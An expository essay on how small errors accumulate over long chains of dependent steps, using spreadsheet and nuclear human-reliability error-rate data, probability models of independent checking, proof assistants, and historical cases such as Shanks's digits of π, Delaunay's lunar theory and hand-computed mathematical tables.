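# Errors in very long human proofs and computations, and what they suggest about machine reasoning

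## How small errors add up over a long chain of steps

Some mathematical proofs run to thousands of pages, and before electronic computers a single calculation could take one person decades. Both consist of small steps, with later results depending on earlier ones. The question is whether a person, a team or a machine can carry out thousands of dependent steps and reach a result that others can safely rely on.

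A *step* is one small operation or inference whose result later ones use, such as adding two digits with a carry or applying a lemma. *Serial reasoning* is work in which each step depends on earlier ones, so the steps can't be divided up and done at the same time. A *fatal error* makes the final result false, while a *repairable error* is a fault in the argument that someone can fix without changing the result. An *outside check* is a test of the work by another person, another method or a program, rather than by the process that produced it, so an author rereading their own proof doesn't count.

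### The chance that every step is right

Suppose every step has the same probability p of being wrong, the *per-step error rate*, and errors at different steps are independent. The probability that all n steps are right is then (1 − p)^n. For small p this is very nearly e^(−np), where np is the expected number of errors, so a thousand steps at one error per thousand have about the same chance of all being right as a million steps at one error per million. David Hume made a verbal argument of this kind about long chains of reasoning in the eighteenth century.

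A worker who errs once in a thousand steps has a 0.999^1000, or about 37%, chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. For an error rate of p per step, the chance of success falls to one half after about 0.69/p steps (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2), which is 693 steps for this worker. Over 10,000 steps, the worker would make ten errors on average, and the chance of making none is about 1 in 22,000. A 90% chance of completing 10,000 steps without an error would require an error rate of about one in 95,000.

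People often underestimate how quickly small errors add up. Raymond Panko, a researcher at the University of Hawaii, has compiled studies of human error since the 1990s, focusing on spreadsheets. In *Thinking is Bad*, Panko (2008) remarks that many people who hear that 5% of formulas are wrong put the chance of an error somewhere in the spreadsheet at only 15% or 20%. The chance is already 40% with ten formulas and over 99% with a hundred.

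### How often people err on small tasks

Researchers have measured the error rate p for many kinds of small task. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) gives about one error in 200 for flipping switches and between one in 50 and one in 20 for writing lines of code. The 2008 compilation gives 0.2% to 0.5% for mechanical actions, such as typing a word or pointing to a cell, and 2% to 5% for whole formulas, sentences or lines of code. Someone who gets 98% of formulas right therefore has about an even chance of writing 35 in a row without an error.

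The higher range is based on two large sets of data. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) lists four collections of industrial code inspections, about 10,000 inspections in all, in which colleagues read a programmer's code to look for mistakes. They found errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines. Inspection teams typically find only 60% to 80% of the errors present, so the true rates were probably nearer 2.4% to 6%. The second set comes from 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone. On average, 3.9% of their cells were wrong.

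An early experiment provides a test of the formula. In *Hitting the Wall*, Panko (1996) asked 72 business undergraduates to build a spreadsheet for a bid on a wall of lava rock or brick, given its dimensions, the wages, the price of materials and a profit margin. The problem needed no specialist knowledge, and the model solution had 25 cells. The students made 30 errors, a rate of 1.7% over the 1,800 cells that 72 model solutions would contain. With n = 25, the formula implies that about 35% of the spreadsheets should contain an error. The actual figure was 27 of the 72, or 38%, so the simple model does well on a short task of fairly uniform difficulty.

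Most of these figures count only the errors that remained after people had corrected some of their own, so the raw error rate is higher. *Metrics for Text Entry Research*, by Soukoreff and MacKenzie, separates the errors that typists correct from those left in the final text, and combines the two into a total error rate. Spreadsheet studies seldom do this, but two of the experiments that Panko lists recorded errors before participants could fix them. The rates were 21% for one group of 14 experienced developers and 9.3% for another of 21. Both experiments counted only formula cells, which raises the rate. A third experiment, which also counted only formula cells, found a rate of 4.3% in work that 92 students had finished on paper. The tasks and the people differed, so the gap only roughly indicates how many errors self-correction removes. Professional software testing removes many more, but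 after several stages of testing, about 0.1% to 0.3% of lines of code still contain errors.

Powell, in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, warns against uncritically using laboratory figures to infer error rates in spreadsheets that organisations use, because the conditions differ. The field evidence is thinner but also suggests that errors are common. A three-person team that checked one large business spreadsheet of 3,856 cells found 45 errors, or 1.2%, and probably missed some. Of 85 working spreadsheets that auditors and others inspected intensively, 94% contained errors.

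Nuclear engineers need similar numbers to estimate how often operators will make mistakes. The method they have used most is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann set out in a draft of *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980). Kelly and Boring describe it in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (2009), a training course for the US nuclear regulator. The analyst breaks a task into subtasks and looks up a nominal error probability for each, multiplies it to allow for stress and experience, adjusts it for dependence on other subtasks, and adds up the probabilities of all the ways the task can fail. The numbers in the tables came from reactor control rooms, bomb assembly and chemical processing, and partly from expert estimates, so they are less empirical than the spreadsheet data. Kelly and Boring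 put ordinary performance between one error in 100 and one in 1,000, and exceptionally good performance between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

Panko reproduces the multipliers for stress and experience from the 1983 edition of the handbook. A step-by-step task follows a formal procedure, while a dynamic task requires diagnosis, decisions and keeping track of several things at once. A novice is someone who has done the task for less than six months.

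| Stress | Kind of task | Skilled worker | Novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Step-by-step | ×2 | ×2 |
| Very low | Dynamic | ×2 | ×2 |
| Optimum | Step-by-step | ×1 | ×1 |
| Optimum | Dynamic | ×1 | ×2 |
| Moderately high | Step-by-step | ×2 | ×4 |
| Moderately high | Dynamic | ×5 | ×10 |

Experience cuts the error rate by at most half, while boredom doubles it. A long hand calculation that follows a fixed procedure resembles a step-by-step task, and finding a new proof resembles a dynamic task, but nobody collected these multipliers to study mathematics.

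### What checking removes

At one error per 200 steps, a job of 10,000 steps would contain about 50 errors. Extra care might bring that down to ten, but it is very unlikely to bring the average down to 0.1. Reliability in a job this long therefore has to come mainly from finding mistakes after they occur.

If a chain of 10,000 steps has ten expected errors, a checker who reviews every step and catches 90% of the errors leaves one on average, and the chance that none remains is e^(−1), about 37%. If a second checker also catches 90%, and misses errors independently of the first, the expected number left falls to 0.1 and the chance that none remains rises to about 90%. In general, for n steps that each have error probability p, k independent passes with detection rate d leave np(1 − d)^k expected errors. The work of checking grows in proportion to k, while each pass reduces the expected errors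 by the same factor, so repeated checking is a far more efficient way to remove errors than taking ever greater care at the first attempt.

A second check helps only if the second checker can catch errors the first missed. If both have the same blind spots, the second pass finds nothing new, one expected error remains, and the chance of a clean result stays at 37%. If half of the errors the first checker missed lie in a shared blind spot, the second pass leaves 0.55 expected errors and a 58% chance of none. An *independent check* is an outside check that is no more likely to be wrong where the work being tested is wrong. *Correlated errors* are errors that two workers or methods tend to make in the same places, so comparing their results does not reveal them. The same problem arises in voting theory when jurors tend to make the same mistakes.

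Real detection rates are mostly well below 90%, though proofreaders reach that level for misspellings that do not form another word. In nine experiments with over 1,000 participants, people inspecting spreadsheets caught 60% of the errors on average. Panko put the rate for programmers inspecting code on their own at 40% to 60% in 2008 but at only 20% to 40% in 2016, so the figure is not settled. If each pass caught 60% of the remaining errors, it would take five fully independent passes to reduce ten errors to about 0.1.

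Checking passes are unlikely to be fully independent. In one experiment that Panko describes, individuals caught 63% of the errors in a spreadsheet and teams of three caught 83%. If their oversights had been unrelated, three people would together have caught 95%. Most of the gap is probably because some errors are hard for everyone to find, though a team can also lose a correct finding in discussion. Another study planted 14 errors of varying complexity. Each of the three hardest was found by fewer than one in ten participants, and nobody found all 14.

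Inspection almost never catches some kinds of error. Panko puts the detection rate at 85% to 99% for typing and pointing slips, 40% to 60% for faulty formulas, and roughly zero for mistakes in the overall model, such as omissions. In the wall experiment, 11 of the 30 errors were the same omission: the student forgot that each crew had two people. If two students who both forgot this had compared answers, their agreement would have seemed to confirm the wrong labour cost. Comparison works better for random slips. Panko recommends entering input data twice and comparing the two versions, since a typist is unlikely to hit the same wrong key in the same place both times.

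People are especially poor at checking their own work. When 19 of the students with wrong spreadsheets got them back, along with 20 minutes of instruction in debugging, three corrected them. By comparison, people looking for errors that an experimenter had planted found about half. Panko suggests that the frame of mind that produced an error may also hide it, and adds that the students' own spreadsheets were often badly laid out. Another reason is that any errors left in finished work are ones its author has already missed while correcting it.

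Nuclear engineers build this dependence into their estimates. THERP has five levels of dependence between two actions, from zero to complete. A simplified method descended from it, which Kelly and Boring also teach, bases the level on whether the same crew performs both actions, whether the actions are close together in time, whether they happen in the same place, and whether the crew has new cues. All four factors indicate high dependence when an author rereads a proof at the same desk on the same evening.

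### Where the simple model fails

Real steps differ in difficulty. This does little harm to the formula, because the chance of success depends on the sum of the individual error probabilities, but it matters a great deal for where to look for errors. If 9,990 steps each have an error rate of one in a million and ten steps each have a rate of one in ten, the chance of an error-free run is about 35%, and the ten hard steps account for 99% of the risk. Panko nevertheless advises against checking only the hard parts of a spreadsheet, because short formulas so outnumber long ones that most errors are probably in the easy parts.

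Errors also come in clusters. A tired worker makes several in an hour, a misunderstood definition spoils every step that uses it, and language models tend to make more errors when their context contains their own earlier ones. For a given average number of errors, clustering makes an error-free result more likely. If the ten expected errors in 10,000 steps come in groups of five, the expected number of groups is two, and the chance of no errors is about 14%, compared with 1 in 22,000 if the errors were independent. Clustering also means that a job with one known error probably has more nearby.

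Kelly and Boring point out that most human errors have no consequences and that people notice and correct many of those that could do harm. If only a fraction f of errors are fatal, the chance that the final result is true is about e^(−npf). With ten expected errors, one in ten of them fatal, that chance is again 37%. The fraction f probably varies far more between kinds of work than p does. In a chain of arithmetic, almost any wrong number makes the answer wrong, whereas a mathematician can often replace a faulty lemma and keep the theorem.

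Some errors are obvious from the result, such as a negative volume, but this helps less than people suppose. People often check whether their results seem reasonable, which Panko regards as a poor safeguard. Their confidence in their own work doesn't offer much protection either. In one experiment, the median participant estimated a 10% chance of having made an error, but 86% of participants had made one.

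### Checking every step by machine

A *proof assistant*, such as Lean, is a program that checks definitions, statements and proofs written in a formal language. *Formalization* means rewriting an ordinary proof in such a language so that the program can check every step. Much of a proof assistant is there for convenience, including search procedures that fill in routine gaps, but their output must pass through the *kernel*, a small part of the program that accepts or rejects each logical step by fixed rules. A fault in a search procedure can waste the user's time, but it cannot get an invalid step into a finished proof as long as the kernel is correct. In the simple model, a correct kernel has a detection rate of 100% for invalid steps, however long the proof is. The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant. A formal statement that differs in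 meaning from the informal one is a *misformalization*, and finding it still takes a human reader or some other check.

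## Two hand computations by one person: Shanks's π and Delaunay's theory of the Moon

Two calculations, each done by one person with pencil and paper, are long enough to test these estimates. William Shanks, who ran a boarding school in the north-east of England, computed π to 530, then 607, then 707 decimal places between about 1850 and 1873. Charles-Eugène Delaunay, a French astronomer, spent about twenty years on an algebraic theory of the Moon's motion, which he published in 1860 and 1867. Later workers found errors that made the last 180 of Shanks's digits useless. They also found errors in Delaunay's theory, but most of his formulas were right.

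### How Shanks calculated

Shanks used a formula that John Machin had found in 1706:

π/4 = 4 arctan(1/5) − arctan(1/239)

Arctan x is the angle, in radians, whose tangent is x. For x between −1 and 1 it equals the infinite sum x − x³/3 + x⁵/5 − x⁷/7 + …. The closer x is to zero, the fewer terms it takes to reach a given accuracy.

Each term takes two long divisions. To get arctan(1/5), Shanks could start with 0.2, divide by 25 to get 1/5³, divide by 25 again to get 1/5⁵ and so on, and then divide 1/5³ by 3, 1/5⁵ by 5 and so on. Hayes points out in *Pencil, Paper, and Pi* (2014) that Shanks described his methods only briefly and may have done some of this in another order. For 707 places he needed 506 terms of this series, each to 709 places. Written out as a single sum, the 253 positive terms would fill a sheet of paper two metres wide and a metre high. The terms of the series for arctan(1/239)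 shrink faster, so it takes only about 149 of them.

The damage a slip does depends on its kind. In long division, every digit of the answer depends on the remainder from the digit before, so one wrong remainder usually makes all the later digits wrong. If the answer is a power of 1/5, the error also carries into the next power, which is calculated from it. Leaving out a digit while copying is just as bad, because every later digit moves one place to the left. Writing a 3 for a 2 does much less harm, because it changes the total by a small fixed amount, which alters a few digits of π but not the later ones.

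Shanks's digits of π came out in three stages. In January 1853 William Rutherford, Shanks's boyhood teacher, published the first 530 places under his own name. Rutherford had confirmed 440 of them, and the rest were right apart from a few misprints and the last two digits. That spring Shanks published 607 places in a privately printed book. He then stopped work on π for twenty years before adding another hundred.

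### What went wrong

Shanks published the individual terms of his main series only to 530 places, so nobody can look up their later digits. To find the error, Hayes took the difference between the true value of arctan(1/5) and Shanks's value, subtracted it from each of the 506 terms in turn, and looked for a result that a simple slip could have produced. He found one in the term 1/(497 · 5^497), where Shanks had left out a zero at the 531st decimal place and so moved every later digit one place left. This term is a repeating decimal with a period of 210 digits, so Shanks could extend it just by copying earlier digits, and he probably skipped the zero while copying.

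That slip reproduces 39 of the wrong digits in Shanks's arctan(1/5). The next 33 come from the term 1/(145 · 5^145), where he seems to have dropped five digits at the 569th place and again closed up the gap. After the 601st place there is a further error that Hayes could not explain, and the sum for arctan(1/239) is wrong from the 592nd place, also for unknown reasons. *A New Approximation to π* (Smith, Wrench and Ferguson, 1947) lists another error, of one unit in the 533rd place of arctan(1/5), which also appears in Hayes's comparison as a 3 where a 2 should be. That makes four or five errors, and they look clerical rather than mathematical.

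Many accounts, including MacTutor's biography *William Shanks* (University of St Andrews) and the entry *Shanks, William* (2008) in the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, say instead that Shanks omitted two terms. This cannot be literally true. The term 1/(145 · 5^145) has its first non-zero digit at the 104th decimal place, so omitting it would have spoiled π from about the 103rd place. These accounts probably shorten what D. F. Ferguson, who discovered the errors, wrote. Ferguson described two omissions *within* terms, a missing zero in one and all the digits from the 569th place onwards in the other. He identified the second term correctly, but Hayes found that dropping five digits from it produces Shanks's figures, while cutting it off at the 569th place does not.

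According to MacTutor, Shanks calculated new digits all morning and spent the afternoon checking them. Nobody knows exactly how he checked them, but his checks could have missed these errors. If a number in a column lacks a digit, adding the column twice gives the same wrong total. To catch the slip, Shanks would have had to check the copied number itself. He corrected some errors in 1873, but he left the serious ones in and used them to calculate another hundred digits.

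### How Ferguson found the errors

An independent calculation finished in 1854 had confirmed Shanks's first 500 places, and apparently nobody tested the later ones for another ninety years. People accepted them "with unquestioning awe", as Time magazine put it. Ferguson, who taught at the Royal Naval College, began a new calculation in 1944 or 1945 (the sources differ) with another formula, which he knew from a trigonometry textbook:

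π/4 = 3 arctan(1/4) + arctan(1/20) + arctan(1/1985)

Ferguson's result disagreed with Shanks's at the 528th place. Shanks's error first appears at the 530th place of arctan(1/5), but the formula for π multiplies that value by 16, so the error appears two places earlier in π. Ferguson rechecked his own work, the disagreement remained, and by January 1946 he had traced it to the missing zero. The error had stood for more than ninety years. *Shanks, Ferguson and π (1971)* remarks that some recent books still gave Shanks's 707 places without mentioning the mistake.

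Ferguson checked Shanks's value of π with a new formula, whose series had different terms and different repeating patterns to copy. This made his check more independent than doing the same sums twice, as the offices that produced mathematical tables did.

Ferguson also tested each step by undoing it. After dividing a power of 1/4 by 16 to get the next one, he multiplied the result by 4,096 and compared it with the power three steps back. After dividing by the odd number, he multiplied back. He then copied the term onto the sheet for the final sum and multiplied the copy by the odd number too, a test that would have exposed Shanks's missing zero. He had also calculated arctan(5/99) separately, and it agreed to 710 places with the sum of arctan(1/20) and arctan(1/1985), which should equal it.

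Ferguson's checkers then made errors too. John Wrench and Levi Smith recalculated π with Machin's formula and published 808 places in 1947. They had used duplicate machine calculations and arithmetical tests throughout, and their value matched Ferguson's to 710 places, where his ended. Their first wrong digit was the 723rd. Ferguson extended his own calculation to 812 places and found errors in Wrench's work, and Wrench independently found another. *A New Approximation to π*, by Ferguson and Wrench (1948), corrects 12 digits in its conclusion. These digits are scattered among correct ones, so the errors were of the milder kind that leaves later digits intact.

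A check with a second formula later exposed a computer's error in the same way. *Calculation of π to 100,000 decimals* (Daniel Shanks and Wrench, 1962) describes an eight-hour run in July 1961, followed by a check of under four and a half hours that used a different combination of arctangents. The results agreed for only 70,695 places. The first run had an error in one arctangent, and after the machine recomputed it, the two values matched to the end.

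### Other values of π with wrong endings

Shanks was not unusual in making an error. The table combines MacTutor's *A chronology of π* with Math Lair's *Chronology of Calculating π*, a less authoritative list used for the Sharp, Dase and Clausen figures. "Correct" means the number of places before the first error.

| Calculator | Year | Places given | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 1699 | 72 | 71 |
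| De Lagny | 1719 | 127 | 112 |
| Vega | 1794 | 140 | 136 |
| Rutherford | 1841 | 208 | 152 |
| Dase | 1844 | 205 | 200 |
| Clausen | 1847 | 250 | 248 |
| Shanks | 1873 | 707 | 527 |

Errors in the last few digits probably come from rounding. Each of several hundred terms is cut off at the last place, and these small errors add up, so a careful person carries some extra digits and drops them at the end. De Lagny's error, however, seems to have been a single wrong digit, a 7 instead of an 8 in the 113th place.

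Rutherford's own earlier value is the most instructive failure. In *Computation of the Ratio of the Diameter of a Circle (1841)*, he wrote that he or others had verified almost every part of the work, and presumed that the value was accurate to the 208th place. It was wrong from the 153rd. The longest earlier value he knew of, in a manuscript at Oxford, had 152 places, so his figures were right only as far as he could compare them with another value. William Henry Smyth's referee report on Rutherford's next paper notes that he had corrected the error by February 1853.

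### How often Shanks slipped

None of these writers estimated Shanks's error rate, but the counts above allow a rough calculation. The two series together have about 655 terms, and each term took two divisions. An average division had some 350 digits, since later terms begin with longer runs of zeros. That comes to nearly 460,000 digit steps, with four or five surviving errors, or roughly one per 100,000 steps.

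The estimated error rate could easily be off by a factor of two or three. Adding up the terms took perhaps another 230,000 digit steps, which would lower the rate, while the repeating decimals that Shanks could copy instead of calculating would raise it. The estimate also leaves out the errors he caught himself.

Even so, this is very good work. One error in 100,000 steps is at the top of the range that nuclear engineers allow for exceptional human performance, and about 2,000 times lower than the error rate of people writing spreadsheet formulas. But at that rate, the chance of completing 460,000 independent steps without an error is only about 1%.

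The errors were also clustered: according to Hayes, they all date from March or April 1853, when Shanks was extending his value from 530 to 607 places. By the same arithmetic, that stage took about 84,000 digit steps, or about 20,000 for each error, and no error of this kind survives from the 260,000 steps before it. If the four errors had been spread at random over the whole job, the chance of all of them falling in that stage would be about one in a thousand. Rutherford's checking, which covered most of the first stage, explains part of the difference. Hayes guesses that Shanks was hurrying to get the book to its subscribers, or that his eyesight was beginning to fail at 41.

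### Delaunay's theory of the Moon

Delaunay set out to find formulas for the Moon's position as the Sun's pull disturbs its orbit around the Earth. He wrote the Moon's longitude, latitude and parallax (which gives its distance) as sums of sines and cosines. The coefficients are exact fractions multiplied by powers of five small quantities. One of these, m, is the Sun's average rate of motion across the sky divided by the Moon's, or about 1/13. The others are the eccentricities of the Moon's and Earth's orbits, the tilt of the Moon's orbit, and the ratio of the Moon's distance to the Sun's. The *order* of a term is roughly the number of small factors in it, so terms of high order tend to be tiny.

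Deprit, Henrard and Rom (1971), in *Analytical Lunar Ephemeris*, describe the four stages of Delaunay's work. He first changed variables repeatedly to remove the periodic terms from the Hamiltonian, the function from which the equations of motion follow. He then put the new variables into the expressions for the Moon's position, defined more convenient constants for the average motion, the eccentricity and the tilt, and finally substituted those constants into the expressions too. The resulting formulas fill about 120 pages, and the formula for longitude alone has 460 different sine terms.

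A direct test of such a theory is to put its formulas into the equations of motion and see whether both sides agree. Cayley (1892), in *Note on the Lunar Theory*, wrote that this could "hardly be hoped for" with Delaunay's results, because it would take more labour than the original calculation, possibly much more. He did it for a few of the lowest terms and found that they agreed.

Comparing Delaunay's theory with rival theories took less work. Cayley found a missing factor in Giovanni Plana's theory and suggested in *Note on Plana's Lunar Theory (1862–63)* that it might explain some of the differences between Plana's results and Delaunay's. In the 1890s Ernest Brown put a numerical value for m into Delaunay's series, compared the results with his own coefficients and found several doubtful places. In 1901 Henri Andoyer reported that most of Delaunay's longitude terms of orders 8 and 9 were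 wrong.

The full recalculation came in 1970, when Deprit, Henrard and Rom published "Lunar Ephemeris: Delaunay's Theory Revisited" in *Science*. They used a computer and a different method of changing variables. One part of the job ran for 28 hours without a break on an IBM 360-44, as Deprit recalls in *L'algèbre symbolique en mécanique céleste* (1996). The team needed some way to check its own program, and chose to compare the output term by term with Delaunay's printed formulas, so the old hand calculation also served as a test of the machine. The 1971 paper lists these corrections:

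| Formula | Corrections | Sine terms affected |
|---|---|---|
| Motion of the perigee (the Moon's closest point) | 4 | – |
| Motion of the node (where its orbit crosses the plane of the Earth's) | 3 | – |
| Longitude, to order 7 | 49 | 38 of 460 |
| Latitude, to order 7 | 45 | 35 of 423 |
| Parallax, to order 5 | 0 | 0 |

Some popular retellings give Delaunay only three errors. That number can't cover the final formulas, which needed 101 corrections.

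Several of these errors probably come from one addition mistake that Delaunay made while collecting like terms in the Hamiltonian. Deprit and colleagues think it may have caused the errors of orders 5 and 7 in the motions of both the perigee and the node. In one coefficient for the node, Delaunay's numerator was 23 instead of 33. Brown found this error in 1897 and gave the right value. He also recognized that Delaunay's 73,423 in another coefficient was wrong, but he proposed 73,413, and the computer's answer was 72,873.

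When a program and a printed book disagree, the error may be in the program. In this case, some outside evidence supports the program, since two of its larger corrections to the longitude are identical to ones Andoyer published in 1902.

Delaunay also left out some terms to save labour, and a complete seventh-order latitude would need 164 additions. Beyond the seventh order, he often estimated terms by extrapolating from the two previous orders. This may be why so many of them are wrong, as Andoyer claimed of orders 8 and 9 and Deprit and colleagues confirmed in spot checks. In the motion of the perigee, Delaunay's coefficients of m⁸ and m⁹ were about 6% and 8% too large.

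### Why one result lost its tail

Shanks combined all his terms into a single number, so a dropped digit in any of them made every later digit of his result wrong. Delaunay's work produced hundreds of separate coefficients. A slip in one of the last substitutions made one fraction wrong without affecting the others, and only an early mistake, like the one in the Hamiltonian, could affect several formulas.

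The two men also needed different things from their results. Most of Delaunay's errors were in small terms, and researchers were still using his formulas around 1970 to study satellites in lunar orbit and laser signals returned from the Moon. Shanks's error was far smaller, well under one part in 10^500, and could not have affected any practical use of π, but it ruined his result because the result was the digits themselves.

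By the usual account, Delaunay spent ten years calculating and ten more checking. Shanks spent half of each working day on checks, so the two men spent about the same share of their time checking. However, Delaunay's printed volumes include the intermediate stages, which let later workers trace wrong coefficients back to a single addition. Beyond 530 places, Shanks's book gives only the final sums, and two of his errors remain unexplained.

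Shanks and Delaunay both did their worst work while extending a finished calculation, Shanks beyond 530 places of π and Delaunay beyond the seventh order. Rutherford's first value of π went wrong one place past the end of the Oxford manuscript's value, and Wrench's went wrong 13 places past the end of Ferguson's.

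## Mathematical tables made by teams of human computers

Shanks and Delaunay each worked alone, and most of their errors stood until somebody redid the calculation decades later. Publishers of tables for navigation and surveying could not wait that long, so many paid two *human computers*, people employed to calculate by hand, to do the same work and a third person to compare the results. This caught many slips, but it failed whenever the two calculations were less independent than they looked.

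### Two computers and a comparer

The British *Nautical Almanac* began in 1767. It gave predicted positions of the Moon so sailors could work out their longitude by measuring the Moon's distance from a star. Croarken (2003), in *Mary Edwards*, counts 35 computers who worked on it between 1765 and 1811. According to Colonial Williamsburg's *The story of Mary Edwards*, Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, hired two computers for the first half of each year, two for the second, and a "comparer" to check their work and correct mistakes.

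If two computers each get one entry in 200 wrong and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on only about one entry in 40,000, and even then they will usually give different wrong numbers. This assumes that they work separately. Joseph Keech and Reuben Robbins, two of Maskelyne's computers, copied from each other, so their agreement was worthless as a check. Maskelyne paid for each month of tables finished (£6 5s in the case of John Edwards, who started in 1773), so a computer who copied earned the same money for less work.

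Honest computers can also agree on a wrong answer. Dionysius Lardner's *The calculating engine* (1834), an essay promoting Charles Babbage's planned calculating machine, describes a star catalogue that two people had calculated separately. Both gave the same wrong position for the star χ Cephei, and the examiner who compared their work missed the error. The astronomer Francis Baily suspected a mistake and recalculated the position, but he got the same wrong number and noticed his error only when he went over the work again. Some step in the calculation must have led all three to the same mistake. Similarly, programs written separately for the same task tend to fail on the same inputs.

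### De Prony's French tables

In 1793 the French government asked the engineer Gaspard de Prony for tables of sines and logarithms more accurate than any before. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so people used them for most heavy calculation. De Prony divided the labour as in the pin factory in Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations*. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a group who knew calculus worked out starting values and checked the results, and the rest only added and subtracted. De Prony later claimed to have had 150 to 200 computers, but Roegel (2011), in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, concludes from pay records and other documents that there were probably never more than 20 or 25.

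The computers only had to add because de Prony used the method of differences. The cubes 1, 8, 27 and 64 differ by 7, 19 and 37. Those numbers differ by 12 and 18, which differ by 6, and the 6 stays the same throughout a table of cubes. Adding 6 to 18 gives 24, adding 24 to 37 gives 61, and adding 61 to 64 gives 125, the next cube. Logarithms have no constant difference, but their higher differences change so slowly that a computer could usually treat one of them as constant for 200 entries. The last entry of each run should nearly match the next starting value, which the more skilled group had calculated separately.

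Two sections of computers did all this independently. They finished in about 1796, and each section's set of tables filled 17 large volumes. Roegel sampled both sets and found them nearly identical, including their mistakes. When two results disagreed, someone evidently redid one of them until they matched, so the sets can agree on a wrong value.

One shared error began when someone copied a fourth difference to the top of a new page of sines and wrote a 4 for a 9, an error of 5 in the 29th decimal place. Each column of differences is used to calculate the one before it, so the resulting error in the sine after k rows is 5 times the number of ways of choosing four things from k. After 100 rows the error is 19,606,125 in the 29th place, exactly the difference between the value in the manuscripts and the one that correct additions would have given. The sine was then wrong by two units in the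 22nd place, the last place meant to be correct. A separate calculation, working backwards from a later starting value, gave the correct figure. Both values are in the manuscripts, but nobody seems to have acted on the disagreement.

A second case looks like copying between the two sets. In an auxiliary table, one computer added 3,525 to 858,338 and got 862,863 instead of 861,863. Someone found the mistake and corrected the entries that followed, but only to the end of a page. The next twelve pages depend on the wrong sum in both sets, even though the second computer had added correctly. The error ended only where the skilled group had supplied new starting values.

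Roegel thinks the computers probably slipped these pages past their checkers. In the 1870s, the Scottish table maker Edward Sang accused de Prony's computers of exchanging sheets and correcting them to match. Sang had never seen the manuscripts, and Roegel thinks the general accusation is exaggerated but may be right in isolated cases like this one.

The skilled group calculated the logarithms of the numbers up to 10,000 themselves, to 19 decimal places, and apparently never compared their two versions properly. Comparing them would not have helped much. Among the last 105 of these logarithms, each version has 102 wrong values, but the versions disagree on only 21, so a comparison would have missed 82 wrong values. Nearly all the errors are too small to affect the 12 places that the project aimed to guarantee. Most are in the same direction, perhaps because the group left the same small term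 of a formula out of both versions.

The logarithm of 1082 has a more serious error in both versions, an 8 instead of a 7 in the tenth decimal place. Two of de Prony's computers noticed that Henry Briggs's table of 1624 had a different figure. Briggs was right, but because the two versions agreed with each other, de Prony took Briggs's figure for a mistake and listed it as one, although the correct value also appeared elsewhere in de Prony's own tables.

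In *Remarks on the Great Logarithmic and Trigonometrical Tables*, Sang explains that when he calculated his own logarithms to 28 places, he connected each prime number with two distinct sets of other primes, which amounted to calculating each logarithm by two independent processes. Ferguson later did something similar when he used a new formula to check Shanks's π.

### Checking a table by its differences

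Differences also let one person test a finished table without recalculating it. Suppose someone making a table of cubes mistakenly carries a ten and writes 226 instead of 216 for the cube of 6.

| Row | Values |
|---|---|
| Cubes of 1 to 11, with one error | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125, **226**, 343, 512, 729, 1000, 1331 |
| First differences | 7, 19, 37, 61, 101, 117, 169, 217, 271, 331 |
| Second differences | 12, 18, 24, 40, 16, 52, 48, 54, 60 |
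| Third differences | 6, 6, 16, −24, 36, −4, 6, 6 |
| Fourth differences | 0, 10, −40, 60, −40, 10, 0 |

In a correct table of cubes, all the fourth differences are zero. An error of size e in one entry changes five consecutive fourth differences to e, −4e, 6e, −4e and e, centred on the wrong entry. This pattern shows the mistake's position and size, whereas a disagreement between two computers shows only that one of them is wrong. Mary Clem, who worked at the Iowa State Statistical Lab in the early twentieth century, developed what The Christian Science Monitor calls "zero checks", which also used quantities that should be zero if the work is right.

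Rounding limits how small an error the method can detect. Each entry in a rounded table can be off by up to half a unit in its last place. The coefficients of a fourth difference have absolute values of 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, which add up to 16, so rounding alone can contribute up to 8 units. An error of one unit in an entry contributes at most 6 and can easily go unnoticed.

Checking the differences between neighbouring entries can also miss an error that changes smoothly from one entry to the next. The first cotangent in the *Opus Palatinum*, a large set of trigonometric tables published in 1596, was wrong in its last nine places. The method of calculation carried the error from entry to entry, and it shrank so slowly that it disappeared only on the 86th page. Neighbouring entries were wrong by nearly the same amount, so their differences would have looked almost normal.

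### How many errors Lardner found, and where they came from

Lardner wanted to show that only a machine could produce reliable tables. According to the Computer History Museum's *Dionysius Lardner*, he had used errors in tables as a dramatic device in his lectures on Babbage's engine, because his hosts thought the subject too difficult for their audiences. He chose striking examples, but he gave specific figures.

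| Tables | Errors | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 40 sets of tables picked at random | over 3,700 | the tables' own lists of errata |
| Solar and lunar tables long used to prepare the *Nautical Almanac* | over 500 | Baily, while using them |
| One page of Hutton's multiplication table | about 40 | recalculation of the page |
| First edition of the tables that sailors needed with the *Almanac* | over 1,000 | one reader |
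| Tables for correcting the Moon's observed distance from stars | over 1,100 | a printed list of errata, itself partly wrong |

These counts include only the errors that somebody found, so the true totals were higher. Lardner does not say how many entries the tables contained, so the counts can't be converted into error rates. A table may also have a long list of errata partly because its readers checked it carefully.

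The best evidence on the causes of errors comes from Taylor's logarithms of 1792. A comparison with an unpublished French table, calculated independently, revealed 19 errors. Lardner attributes 18 of them to mistakes in carrying, with a carry missing in 11 entries and one too many in seven. The other was a printing error in which a 9 turned upside down and became a 6.

The 18 wrong entries came from fewer slips, since one forgotten carry made six consecutive sines too small. Lardner counts 12 original mistakes, six of each kind, but there were probably only 11. Two of his 12 are in the logarithms of the tangent and cotangent of the same angle, which must add up to a fixed total. The two wrong values still do, probably because the computer had obtained one from the other, so testing the sum would have missed the error. A check by differences could have caught all 19, because even the smallest,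 an upside-down 9 that changed the last place by three units, would have produced a fourth difference of about 18.

Copying results onto a clean sheet for the printer was another source of error, which Lardner mentions but does not count. The French manuscripts contain some likely examples besides the 4 written for a 9. Army geographers who used one set to prepare a shorter table, published in 1891, found single wrong digits in the logarithms of 72,587 and 78,447. The other set has both digits right, so double computation had produced the information needed to find the errors, but nobody had fully compared the two sets.

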